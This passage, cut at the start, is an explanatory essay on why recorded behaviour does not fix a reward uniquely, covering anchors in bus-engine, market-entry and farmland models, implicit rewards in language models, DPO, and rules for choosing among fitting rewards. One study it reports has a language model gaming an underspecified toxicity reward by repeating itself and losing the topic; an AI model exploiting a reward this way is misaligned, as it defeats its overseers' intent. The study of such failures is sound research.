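| Worn | Replace | 0.5 | −4 | 0.53 |

Both columns predict the manager's choices perfectly, but the manager's motives differ between them. Under the price anchor, the manager pays for replacements to avoid the running costs of a worn engine. Under the keeping anchor, worn engines cost nothing extra to run and the manager enjoys replacing them.

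### Which predictions survive

Economists call a hypothetical change, such as the lower Danish car tax, a *counterfactual*. The table shows the percentages of fresh and worn engines that the manager would replace after each of four such changes.

| Change | Price anchor | Keeping anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 50 | 10 and 50 |
| Rebate of 1 on each replacement | 18 and 67 | 18 and 67 |
| Ban on replacing fresh engines | 0 and 48 | 0 and 48 |
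| Replacement costs rise by 25 per cent | 5 and 32 | 6 and 52 |
| Half the fresh engines that the manager keeps are still fresh next month | 7 and 64 | 11 and 44 |

The anchors give the same predictions for the rebate and the ban, but different ones for the other two changes. For worn engines, even the direction of the predicted effect differs.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues explain why. The choice probabilities determine how much better it would be to take one action forever than another. If the engine is fresh at the start, keeping it forever costs 23.3 under the price anchor, and replacing it every month costs 40. Under the keeping anchor, the two plans cost 0 and 16.7. The difference is 16.7 in both cases, and a prediction that depends only on such differences is the same under every anchor.

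A rebate of 1 per replacement makes the second plan cheaper by 10 under either anchor. A 25 per cent price rise makes the second plan more expensive by 10 under the price anchor but by only 4.2 under the keeping anchor, because the size of a percentage rise depends on the level of the cost and not just on differences.

They prove that only three kinds of change to the rewards have the same effect on behaviour under every normalisation, whatever the transition rule: adding amounts specified in advance, multiplying all rewards by the same number, and adding the same number to all of them. Removing an action also has the same effect under every normalisation if the remaining actions lead where they did before. Adding amounts specified in advance has the same effect on the manager's welfare under every normalisation too.

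This affects Rust's counterfactual, in which he varied the cost of replacement to see how many engines the company would buy. If the cost rises by an amount we specify, the records determine the answer. If it rises by a percentage, perhaps because mechanics' wages go up, the answer also depends on Rust's restrictions.

Changes to the transition rule generally aren't safe, as the redirected west door showed. But the last row of the table doesn't depend on every detail of the price anchor. If the true price is 8 instead of 4, every entry in that column falls by the same amount, and the prediction for more durable engines stays at 7 and 64 per cent. That prediction requires only that replacement costs the same for fresh and worn engines. The prediction for the 25 per cent price rise also depends on the price itself.

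### Firms entering and leaving a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated a firm that can enter or leave a market. It pays an entry cost, then a fixed cost in each period it stays, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Economists rarely have data on these amounts, so they usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. The last four rows of the table give the probability, in per cent, that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

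| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Entry without a subsidy | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Entry with a subsidy of 10 per cent of the entry cost | 80.3 | 72.5 | 99.8 |
| Entry if high, medium and low demand become equally likely | 87.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 |

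In the true model the two subsidies are equal, since 10 per cent of the entry cost of 9 is 0.9. With the scrap value set to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, so the percentage subsidy acts as a tax and entry falls. With the fixed cost set to zero, the estimated entry cost is far too high, which makes the percentage subsidy so large that almost every firm enters.

In the last row, the transition rule changes but the answer is still the same in every column. The firm can't influence demand, and demand affects only its operating profit, which the economist can calculate from prices and quantities. The unknown costs don't vary with demand. If they did, this prediction would generally depend on the normalisation too. Many published studies of markets with higher or lower volatility rely on an assumption of this kind.

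### What farmland prices add

Kalouptsidi and colleagues ran a test with real data on fields in several hundred US counties. Each year, a farmer either plants crops or doesn't, and the state includes how long the field has gone without crops. In an earlier model, Scott (2013) set the cost of not planting to zero, whatever the field's history.

They compared this anchor with a method that uses farmland resale prices. If a field sells for what it is worth to its owner, its price measures V, the part of the model that choices do not determine. Crop returns in dollars set the scale, and one unit of reward is worth about $734 an acre.

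| Average cost of planting, in dollars per acre | Zero anchor | Resale prices |
|---|---|---|
| After a year with crops | 722 | 1,229 |
| After one year without crops | 2,584 | 1,119 |

The confidence intervals are wide, but a statistical test rejected the zero anchor. The estimates based on that anchor are also hard to believe, because leaving a field unplanted for a year should not more than triple the cost of planting it.

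Both methods give a long-run elasticity of 0.57, which means a lasting 10 per cent rise in crop returns would increase cropland by about 5.7 per cent. This counterfactual changes only the returns, and the data show how returns affect planting.

A fertiliser tax gives a different result. Resting a field lets its nutrients recover, so the tax raises the cost of planting crops two years in a row by 10 per cent of what a year's rest would save. Cropland grows by 32 per cent under the zero anchor, but shrinks by half as much with resale prices. The zero anchor implies that resting a field makes planting more expensive, so the saving is negative and the tax becomes a subsidy.

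Using resale prices also requires assuming that a field's price equals its value to the farmer who works it. This assumption is more plausible when there are many similar farmers, and an economist can at least compare the fields that sell with those that don't.

### Newer methods

Researchers in both fields now use anchors with flexible models such as neural networks. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2026, first released in 2025), Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain train a network to estimate Q by minimising the sum of two errors. The first is the network's error in predicting the demonstrator's choices, which determines the differences between Q-values in each state. The second is its violation of the Bellman equation for the anchor action only, which determines the level of those values.

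The method doesn't need a separate model of the transition rule, which is hard to estimate when there are many states. In simulations of Rust's bus problem, including a version with a very large state space, it matched or outperformed existing methods. It recovers rewards only in states the demonstrator can reach, so an anchor doesn't determine default behaviour in the states the demonstrator can't reach.

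Comparing policies doesn't always require an anchor. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that using the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition rule and the discount factor stay the same.

We can check this with the bus engines. If the engine starts fresh, keeping it forever is worth log 0.9 + 9 × log 0.5 = −6.3, and replacing it every month is worth 10 × log 0.1 = −23.0. The difference is 16.7, the same as under both anchors.

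When a question does require a particular reward, economists generalise the anchor by choosing a reference policy and specifying the average reward it earns in each state. This selects exactly one of the rewards that fit. An anchor action is the special case in which the reference policy always takes that action. Another option is to make the rewards in each state add up to zero, which gives 1.33 for keeping a fresh engine and −1.33 for replacing it, and 0.23 and −0.23 for the same choices with a worn engine.

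The average can also come from data, if someone has measured the rewards of actions that follow the reference policy. The confidence intervals that van der Laan and colleagues provide for the results account for error from the limited number of recordings, but not for the possibility that the chosen average is wrong.

### Knowledge or convention

Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. But a model with the wrong anchor can fit every choice and still make wrong predictions, which is why Rawat and Rust call the anchor "far from innocuous".

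Both are right, but about different uses. Kang and colleagues say that an arbitrary anchor is justified if any reward compatible with the behaviour will do. An economist who treats the anchor as a convention can still predict the effect of the rebate or the ban and compare policies in the existing environment, but shouldn't report that a worn engine costs 2.55 a month to run or predict how the manager would respond to more durable engines, because those claims require the anchor to be true.

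We can know that an anchor is right only if we have evidence other than the choices, since the choices fit every anchor equally well. An invoice is evidence of an engine's price, but it doesn't show that replacement costs the same at every mileage, because the old engine's resale value may depend on how far it has run. In shipping, where data on scrap values exist, Kalouptsidi found in 2014 that these values vary widely from one state to another, so no constant, including zero, would have been a good guess.

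Rawat and Rust give an example of an anchor with a better justification. In a 2026 study, Lee and colleagues estimated what readers of serialised fiction get from each episode, using the text as part of the state. A reader can stop for good at any episode, and Lee and colleagues set the reward for stopping and everything after it to zero. They then used the estimates to test pricing plans and found that publishers would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

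Zero is a natural choice for the reward for stopping because a reader who has left no longer pays or reads anything, but it is still an assumption about how people feel when they stop. If readers mind abandoning a story more near its end, the reward for stopping isn't zero there, and the estimated rewards for the late episodes will be wrong.

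## Reading a reward out of a language model

Rust had to estimate Harold Zurcher's choice probabilities from years of maintenance records, but anyone who can run a language model can read the probabilities it calculates before writing each word. Researchers have therefore begun to treat trained models as demonstrators and infer from their answers what their training rewarded.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the usual description of text generation as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because it only adds the token to the text. An end marker leads to a final state with no further reward, and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

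The model gives each token a score, called a *logit*, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A soft-optimal demonstrator chooses in the same way, so the closed formula for its rewards applies:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

As in the three-room building, the logarithm of the probability is one reward that always fits. We get it by setting λ to 1 and V to zero everywhere.

### Adding up a whole answer

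When we add the formula over all the tokens of an answer, the V terms in the middle cancel, as in the shaping theorem. V is zero after the end marker, so only the prompt's V remains:

total reward = λ log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt).

Suppose someone asks a model whether the towpath is open. The model begins its answer with "Yes", "No" or "Not". "Yes" and "No" are complete answers, while "Not" is followed by "today" with probability 0.8 or "yet" with probability 0.2, and then the answer ends. The last two columns show the log-probabilities with potential shaping added, the first with Φ = 3 in the state after "Not" and the second with Φ = −5 at the prompt.

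| Token or answer | Probability | Log-probability | Φ = 3 after "Not" | Φ = −5 at the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 4.31 |
| No | 0.3 | −1.20 | −1.20 | 3.80 |
| Not | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1.39 | 3.39 |
| today (after "Not") | 0.8 | −0.22 | −3.22 | −0.22 |
| Whole answer "Yes" | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 4.31 |
| Whole answer "Not today" | 0.16 | −1.83 | −1.83 | 3.17 |

"Yes" beats "Not today" by 1.14 under all three rewards. Comparisons of two answers to the same prompt are therefore free of shaping.

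The model's behaviour does not determine the reward for a single token. Three rewards that fit the behaviour equally well assign "not" −1.61, 1.39 and 3.39. A fourth fits just as well and assigns it 0, because this reward is zero for every token before the end marker, where it equals the log-probability of the whole answer.

Comparisons across prompts fail too. If the model assigns probability 0.7 to an answer to some other question, that answer's log-probability is −0.36. This is higher than the reward for "Yes" under the first two rewards and lower than under the third.

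The cancellation depends on the answer reaching its end marker and on transitions being deterministic. If software cuts an answer off at a length limit, V of the unfinished text stays in the sum. When a model queries a search engine, the reply is uncertain, and the V terms cancel only on average. Within a single answer, adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so shaping can't cause the trouble it caused when the west door opened into the East room. That trouble could arise if the search engine were replaced.

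### Direct preference optimisation

The same prompt-only term drops out of a training method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The method learns from people's comparisons of two answers to one prompt. The older procedure fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, usually its own earlier version. The best policy for this goal has a closed form, and solving it for the reward gives

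r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers. Estimating this sum takes a lot of computation. But the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of human comparisons, makes the probability of preferring one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Engineers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

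For example, suppose training doubles the probability of "Not today" from 0.16 to 0.32 and halves that of "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.25. With β = 1, the implied reward for "Not today" is higher than that for "Yes" by log 2 + log 2 = log 4, which means that people prefer "Not today" to "Yes" four times out of five.

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), which is the one their method learns. It is unique because the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must add up to 1.

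*From r to Q*, a follow-up by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), extends the equivalence class to potential shaping of individual tokens. A token's log-ratio equals its reward plus V(s′) − V(s), so it measures how much the token improved the expected outcome. This can help locate the part of an answer that made it good or bad. It doesn't show that the token itself was rewarded, and in the standard description of such training, all the reward arrives with the end marker.

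### Whether the softmax makes the reward unique

In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) improve a language model's reasoning with rewards calculated from its own logits. They accept that rewards with the same optimal policy can differ by a potential, but argue that the softmax fixes the potential because the model has to normalise its probabilities at every step. They say this "effectively eliminates the reward ambiguity".

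A model's probabilities do not determine its logits, because a softmax ignores any number added to all the logits in a state. In the towpath example, if the logits start as the log-probabilities and we subtract 3 from both logits after "Not", no probability changes. But V after "Not" becomes −3. Chen and colleagues calculate a token's reward as its logit minus the V of the next state, so the reward for "Not" rises from −1.61 to 1.39 and the reward for "today" falls to −3.22, as in the second reward column. Rafailov and colleagues had already noted in their 2024 paper that logits "have a free parameter due to the softmax".

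The last layer of a finished language model multiplies an internal representation of the text by a matrix with one row per token. If an engineer adds the same vector to every row, all the logits in a state shift by the same amount. The model then writes exactly as before, but the reward recovered from its logits is different.

Using normalised log-probabilities instead of raw logits gives a unique reward, but only because it sets V to zero. Like choosing an anchor action, this picks one of the many rewards that fit the same behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues use the same one to compare policies.

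Chen and colleagues also describe their reward as the smallest one that fits. This is also false of the log-probabilities, because adding 1 to the rewards of all three first tokens brings each reward closer to zero, and the result still fits. None of this affects the reward they finally train with, since V cancels when they add their own shaping term.

### Answers that nobody sampled

A softmax gives every token some probability, so in theory every text is in a language model's support. In practice, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different continuations of 20 tokens, and any set of recordings contains almost none of them. Common sampling settings also discard unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the most likely ones that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. The discarded tokens then have probability zero, so the texts they lead to are never visited, however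 many samples are recorded.

An observer who can read a model's probabilities doesn't need samples from it. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Pythia-1B, to prefer correct routes through a network, which visit every point once and return to their start, over incorrect ones. The trained model never produced a correct route, but the reward implied by its probabilities, β log(π/π_ref), ranked the correct route higher in 99.3 per cent of test pairs.

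The probabilities still don't show what the people who made the comparisons would have preferred in cases they never saw. Razin and colleagues tested this by training two kinds of reward model from the same language models, using the same comparisons and loss. An *implicit* reward model uses the log-ratio, while an *explicit* one adds a layer that outputs a score.

In a controlled test, four chosen answers agreed with a statement in the prompt and four rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these answers perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models stayed at 100 per cent accuracy, but the implicit ones fell to about 2 per cent, averaged over four language models and three training runs each.

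A score of 2 per cent is much worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues explain that raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning. The two rewards fit the training comparisons perfectly but rank almost every unfamiliar pair in opposite order. Shaping cannot account for this disagreement, because every test compared two answers to the same prompt. The rewards disagreed when the answers were unfamiliar, but not when only the prompts were.

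They then repeated the comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and two realistic training sets, one of general chat and one of mathematics. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Same examples, answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
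| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Neither kind of model is better everywhere. After training on chat, the implicit models did almost 10 points better on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, neither kind did much better than chance on chat and code, despite the 97 per cent score on familiar examples.

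### Recovering a known training reward

Experimenters can check whether a recovered reward is right by first training a model on a reward they know. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two Pythia models of 70 and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to avoid toxic language, then looked for a reward that scored the trained models' non-toxic outputs above the original models' toxic outputs. The recovered reward was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model.

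The recovered rewards correctly classified 84 per cent of 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues then used these rewards to train fresh copies of the models. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs on a standard set of prompts.

| Training | 70 million | 410 million |
|---|---|---|
| None against toxicity | 12.4 | 23.7 |
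| With the original reward | 6.7 | 22.2 |
| With the recovered reward | 6.2 | 22.3 |

The smaller model provides better evidence because, in the larger one, even the original reward barely reduced toxicity, so matching it is a weak test. The experimenters also chose sentences that differed in toxicity, so the method could hardly have recovered anything else. An observer who didn't know what the training had targeted would have to guess which prompts to use.

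Joselowitz and colleagues found eight rewards for the 70-million-parameter model with similarly good classification scores but different magnitudes. They regard this variety as a strength because a user can choose between rewards that penalise toxic text heavily and ones that mainly reward non-toxic text. But subtracting a constant from every score turns a reward for non-toxic text into a penalty for toxic text without changing how any two texts compare. Much of the variety may therefore be only a difference in where zero is set.

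Their reward scores the output without regard to the prompt, as do the rewards in the next two studies. This assumption removes the prompt-only term, since adding a different number for each prompt would give the same text different scores. Rewards can then be compared across prompts, but only if the assumption is true. If the trained model is the best policy for such a reward, training must have changed the log-odds between any two answers by the same amount for every prompt, which an observer could check. The assumption is plausible for toxicity but not for correctness, because "Yes" is the right answer to only some questions.

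### Learning from failures

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, argue for paying more attention to *failures*, which are pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method adds a second component to the reward and trains it on these pairs with a stricter requirement, such as a larger margin between the two scores. They claim that this reduces the number of rewards that fit the comparisons.

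They trained four models of 135 to 410 million parameters to produce less toxic text and, for each model family, collected 20,000 pairs of outputs from before and after training. They identified failures from toxicity labels or, without labels, from small margins. The table shows results for Pythia-410M. AUC is the probability that the reward ranks a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one. The distance compares the recovered reward with the true one after removing differences in scale and baseline, so 0 is a perfect match. The ± figures give the spread.

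| Method | AUC | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.904 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.909 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Maximum margin, failures from small margins | 0.898 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from small margins | 0.922 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

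Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels comes closest to the true reward and that results vary less between runs. But in their table, the version without labels is farther from the true reward than the standard methods are, and that distance varies more for all four failure-based versions.

The theorem behind the claim doesn't help much either. It correctly shows that a stricter margin on some pairs leaves a smaller set of rewards, but that set contains the same rankings as the larger one. If a reward satisfies the ordinary margin of 0.8 on every pair and the method requires 1.6 on the failures, doubling all the scores meets the stricter margin and ranks every text as before. The failures come from comparisons the observer already had, so emphasising them can change which reward the algorithm picks but can't rule out a ranking that fits all the data. Toxicity labels do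 add information, and only the versions that used them got closer to the true reward.

The picks seem useful. About 6 per cent of outputs were toxic from a model trained with the failure-based reward, compared with 9 per cent for a standard recovered reward and 4 per cent for the true reward.

### Keeping many rewards instead of one

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) keep a probability distribution over rewards. They tested models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, again mostly on toxicity, and updated the distribution over five rounds of new comparisons. The distribution narrowed each time, and the rewards ranked pairs more accurately.

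They also found that uncertainty about a text's reward rises with the text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This partly follows from their choice of model, because their reward is a weighted sum of features measured from the training data's average, and uncertainty about the weights has a larger effect when the features are far from that average. An auditor could still use high uncertainty to flag texts for which the recovered reward is unreliable, but low uncertainty shows only that the linear rewards that fit the data agree on that text.

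A language model trained on the average reward from only the first round avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off abruptly. The comparisons had all been between outputs of two ordinary models, so they did not determine how to score text like this. With the rewards from later rounds, the model stayed fluent and on topic, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

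## Choosing among the remaining rewards: a grid world with reversed controls

An algorithm that settles on one reward while the data still allow many can produce a language model that repeats itself to avoid toxic words. An agent that has to act must still choose a reward, and researchers have proposed several rules for doing so. Each rule narrows the choice by assuming something about the demonstrator that the recorded behaviour does not show.

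### Rules that select one reward

One of the oldest rules is to choose the reward under which the demonstrator's actions beat the alternatives by the largest margin. Ng and Russell used it in 2000, and Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich applied it to planning problems in 2006. Multiplying a reward by ten makes every margin ten times larger, so the rule also needs a limit on the size of the rewards.

We can apply it to the three-room building by keeping every entry between −1 and 1 and maximising the sum of the two gaps in the visited rooms. One solution gives 1 for staying in the East room and −1 for everything else. The gap is then 3.42 for going west from the Hall and 3.8 for leaving the East room. Other solutions differ only in the reward for staying in the West room, which can be anything from −1 to 0.62. In all of them, leaving that room is at least as good as staying.

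The rule therefore makes the gaps as large as the limits allow and, as a side effect, determines the default behaviour. Going west looks worst when an agent can earn little in the West room, so the rule selects rewards that offer little there. This choice assumes that the demonstrator strongly preferred its own route to every alternative. Lazzati and Metelli regard the margin as a heuristic that makes sense mainly for imitation.

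Maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2010, models the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the time spent in the East room. As Gleave and Toyer explain, an imitator that matches the demonstrator's expected total for every feature also matches the demonstrator's expected return, whatever the true weights are. Usually many policies match these totals. The method picks the one whose actions are most random, and the learned weights are those for which a soft-optimal agent would follow that policy.

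Gleave and Toyer justify this with a game in which an adversary chooses the true behaviour from everything consistent with the data. The most random policy then minimises the expected penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happens. "Causal" means that only randomness in the agent's own choices counts. If the rule also counted randomness in the environment, it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

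This rule determines the action probabilities, and therefore the gaps and the default behaviour, by assuming that the features cover everything the demonstrator cares about. An observer of the building whose only feature is the time spent in the East room has already assumed that an agent in the West room should leave. The choice of features also limits shaping, because a shaped reward is a candidate only if it is a weighted sum of them.

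Bayesian methods, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, can weigh many rewards instead of picking one. They start with a *prior*, which gives each reward a weight before the observer sees any data, and then raise the weight of rewards that predict the demonstrator's actions well. But no amount of data changes the relative weight of two rewards that make the same predictions, so that ratio comes entirely from the prior, which is an assumption. If the observer initially considers A twice as likely as B, the ratio will still be two to one after a million recordings of an optimal demonstrator starting in the Hall.

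*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* proposes two rules for choosing a reward when the demonstrator is soft-optimal and its rewards may change from step to step. Only the values V are free in that case, so choosing a reward only requires choosing V, which determines the shaping.

The first rule selects the reward that changes least often. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. This provably gives the smallest possible number of changes. The second rule assumes that the reward combines a few unknown features, with weights that vary over time. It puts the rewards for successive steps side by side in a matrix and looks for a matrix of low rank, meaning that every column is a linear combination of the same few columns. Finding the lowest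 rank exactly is hard, so the algorithm minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values instead.

The first rule needs a lot of data. In tests on a 5 × 5 grid with 50 steps, the reward changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes when given either the exact policy or 8 million recorded runs, but it found an average of only 3.5 from 1 million runs and 1.1 from 200,000. With less data, the observer must allow for larger errors in the estimated policy, so a reward with fewer changes fits.

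The second rule did well in a transfer test. The demonstrator's reward depended on two places, a home and a water source, and the observer knew the demonstrator's policy exactly. The experimenters then added walls to the grid, or sticky cells that are hard to leave. The table gives the log-likelihood of the behaviour of an agent with the true reward, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Walls added | Sticky cells added |
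|---|---|---|
| Planned with the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Planned with the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copied from the original grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Planned with a reward whose weights drift at random | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Planned with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The true reward consisted of two features, as the rule assumed. The weights also drifted at random, but the method that assumed this did worse than copying when the experimenters added walls. The constant reward, which rested on a false assumption, did worse than copying in both new grids.

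### Best case, worst case and average case

Lazzati and Metelli classify methods by how they treat the rewards that still fit. *Best-case* methods plan with any one of these rewards and rely on it being close enough to the true one. Most popular algorithms belong to this group. The other two groups use a plan's *regret*, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible return under a given reward. *Worst-case* methods choose the plan whose largest regret across these rewards is smallest. *Average-case* methods weight each reward and minimise the weighted average regret.

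Suppose someone puts an agent in the West room, and the only candidate rewards are A and B. The agent can move to the East room and stay there, or it can stay in the West room forever.

| Plan | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, then stay east | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stay forever | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A best-case method may choose either plan, depending on which reward its algorithm happens to return. The worst-case and average-case methods both choose to leave. (An agent that can randomise does slightly better in the worst case by tossing a coin at each step to decide whether to leave, which gives a regret of 0.91 under both rewards.)

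Multiplying every entry of B by 20 reverses the result of the comparison, even though the new reward fits the demonstrator's route as well as B does and leads to the same behaviour in every room.

| Plan | Regret under A | Regret under 20 × B | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, then stay east | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Stay forever | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Under both methods, the chosen plan is now to stay. The scale of a reward matters when we compare regrets under different rewards. With no limit on the scale, the largest regret of either plan is infinite. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which the largest regret of every policy is infinite, so the worst-case method gives no reason to choose one over another.

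Limiting the reward's entries lets us solve the problem for the entire feasible set instead of just two rewards. If every entry must lie between 0 and 1, leaving can lose at most 1.9 and staying can lose as much as 10, so leaving is the safer plan. The loss from leaving is largest when staying in either the East or the West room earns 1 and everything else earns 0. It cannot be larger because the demonstrator chose not to go west, which limits how attractive the West room can be. This conclusion depends on applying the same limits to every room. An observer who thought the West room might contain something of exceptional value would need different limits.

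The worst-case problem is generally hard to solve in large environments, but the average-case problem is much easier. A plan's return is a weighted sum of the reward entries, so minimising the average regret is the same as planning with the average reward. Averaging A and B gives a reward of −0.5 for both actions in the West room. Under this average reward, leaving is worth −0.5 and staying is worth −5, so leaving is again better.

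### A uniform prior can favour some policies

To take an average, the observer needs a weight for each reward. Ramachandran and Amir proposed giving equal weight to all rewards whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this weighting makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour.

The example has two rooms. In the first, the agent can stay or move to the second. In the second, both actions keep it there. For a very patient agent, staying in the first room is best only if the reward for staying is higher than both rewards in the second room. The prior draws all three rewards at random from the same range, so each is the highest a third of the time. It therefore gives a probability of 1/3 to staying and 2/3 to leaving, although two of the four policies stay and two leave.

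The effect is stronger in the three-room building. Suppose the reward depends only on the room, and each room's reward is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1. Leaving the West room is then the best choice under 95 per cent of the rewards that fit the demonstrator's route. The demonstrator never visited that room, so this figure comes entirely from the prior and the layout of the building.

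Lazzati and Metelli's alternative uses the formula that builds every reward from values and gaps, and limits the values and gaps instead of the rewards. For each policy, the allowed combinations form a box, which the formula turns into a region of rewards. This multiplies the box's volume by |det(I − γP_π)|, where P_π contains the transition probabilities under policy π, so the factor can differ between policies. In the building, once we have fixed the demonstrator's route, the factor is 0.1 if the policy leaves the West room and 0.01 if it stays.

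With equal boxes, leaving would therefore correspond to ten times as many rewards as staying. To correct this, Lazzati and Metelli let the values range further for policies with a smaller factor. Each of the three values can range 2.15 times as far for staying as for leaving, which multiplies the volume by 2.15³, or about 10. All eight policies then have the same weight, so once the recordings rule out six of them, the remaining two have half the weight each.

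### The average reward

The average over this set has a simple form, which Lazzati and Metelli call the *reward centroid*. The values range equally far above and below zero, so they average to zero and the shaping disappears. All the gaps have the same range, so they have the same average. In an unvisited state with k actions, each action is the best one under 1/k of the possible completions of the demonstrator's policy. For an optimal demonstrator, after a change of unit and baseline, the average reward is

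- 1 for the demonstrated action in a visited state
- 0 for any other action in a visited state
- 1/k for every action in an unvisited state.

In the building, both actions in the West room have reward 0.5, while going east from the Hall and staying in the East room each have reward 1. This reward function is also the average of A and B with 1 added to every entry. The Hall's value is 10, so leaving the West room is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, and staying there forever is worth 5. The agent therefore leaves, even though under the prior the demonstrator was equally likely to stay. In general, the rule favours returning to familiar states, where the agent can repeat the demonstrator's actions for a reward of 1 instead of 1/k.

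Lazzati and Metelli also work out what happens when the observer gives the policies unequal weights. The reward for an action in an unvisited state is then the share of the weight on completions that take that action. (Their published statement uses the share on completions that don't take it, but their proof leads to the share on those that do.) If q is the weight on staying in the West room, staying is worth 10q and leaving is worth 10 − q. The agent stays only if q is above 10/11, so the observer would have to be more than about 91 per cent sure that the demonstrator would stay there.

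The centroid is easy to estimate for an optimal demonstrator with a deterministic policy, because the observer only has to know which states the demonstrator visits and what it does in them. If the demonstrator visits n states and reaches the rarest of them in a share p of the runs, then log(n/δ)/p runs are enough to find the centroid exactly with probability 1 − δ, provided each run has at least as many steps as the environment has states. With 20 visited states, the rarest of which appears in one run out of 100, about 600 runs give 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee covers only the centroid, an average reward that may differ from the demonstrator's own.

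### Reversed controls

Lazzati and Metelli tried their rule on a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. In the new environment, the four direction controls are reversed, so "left" moves the agent right, while "stay" works as before. In some tests, they also closed off part of the grid.

Suppose a demonstrator presses "right" three times along a single row of the grid and then stays in the fourth cell. The average reward is 1 for the demonstrated action in each of these four cells, 0 for the other actions in those cells, and 1/5 for every action elsewhere.

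With the controls reversed, an agent in the first cell can press "right" for a reward of 1, which moves it left, off the path. It can then press "left" for a reward of 0.2, which brings it back, and repeat these two moves forever. Or it can press "left" three times for no reward, reach the fourth cell, and collect 1 per step for staying there.

| Discount factor in the new grid | Step off the path and back forever | Walk to the fourth cell and stay |
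|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 12.2 | 17.1 |

The patient agent ends up where the demonstrator did, but the impatient one keeps pressing the button the demonstrator pressed first and never gets there. If the demonstrator's goal was to be in the fourth cell, an agent with that goal would walk there under either discount factor.

Lazzati and Metelli compared the policies from their rule with a mimic, a policy whose pattern of visits and actions in the new grid matches the demonstrator's in the old one as closely as possible. They report that the policies were quite similar for both optimal and randomising demonstrators. The main difference was that the mimic gives more weight to cells where the demonstrator spent more time, while the average reward weights all visited cells equally.

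This comparison shows that the rule replays the demonstrator's actions where it can. It doesn't show that the demonstrator would have wanted this, because the mimic also copies those actions. The grids had only 100 cells, moves were deterministic, and the observer knew the demonstrator's policy exactly, so the simulations don't test how well the method works with limited data or in large environments. Lazzati and Metelli present the simulations as illustrations and say that broader studies could clarify where the method generalises well.

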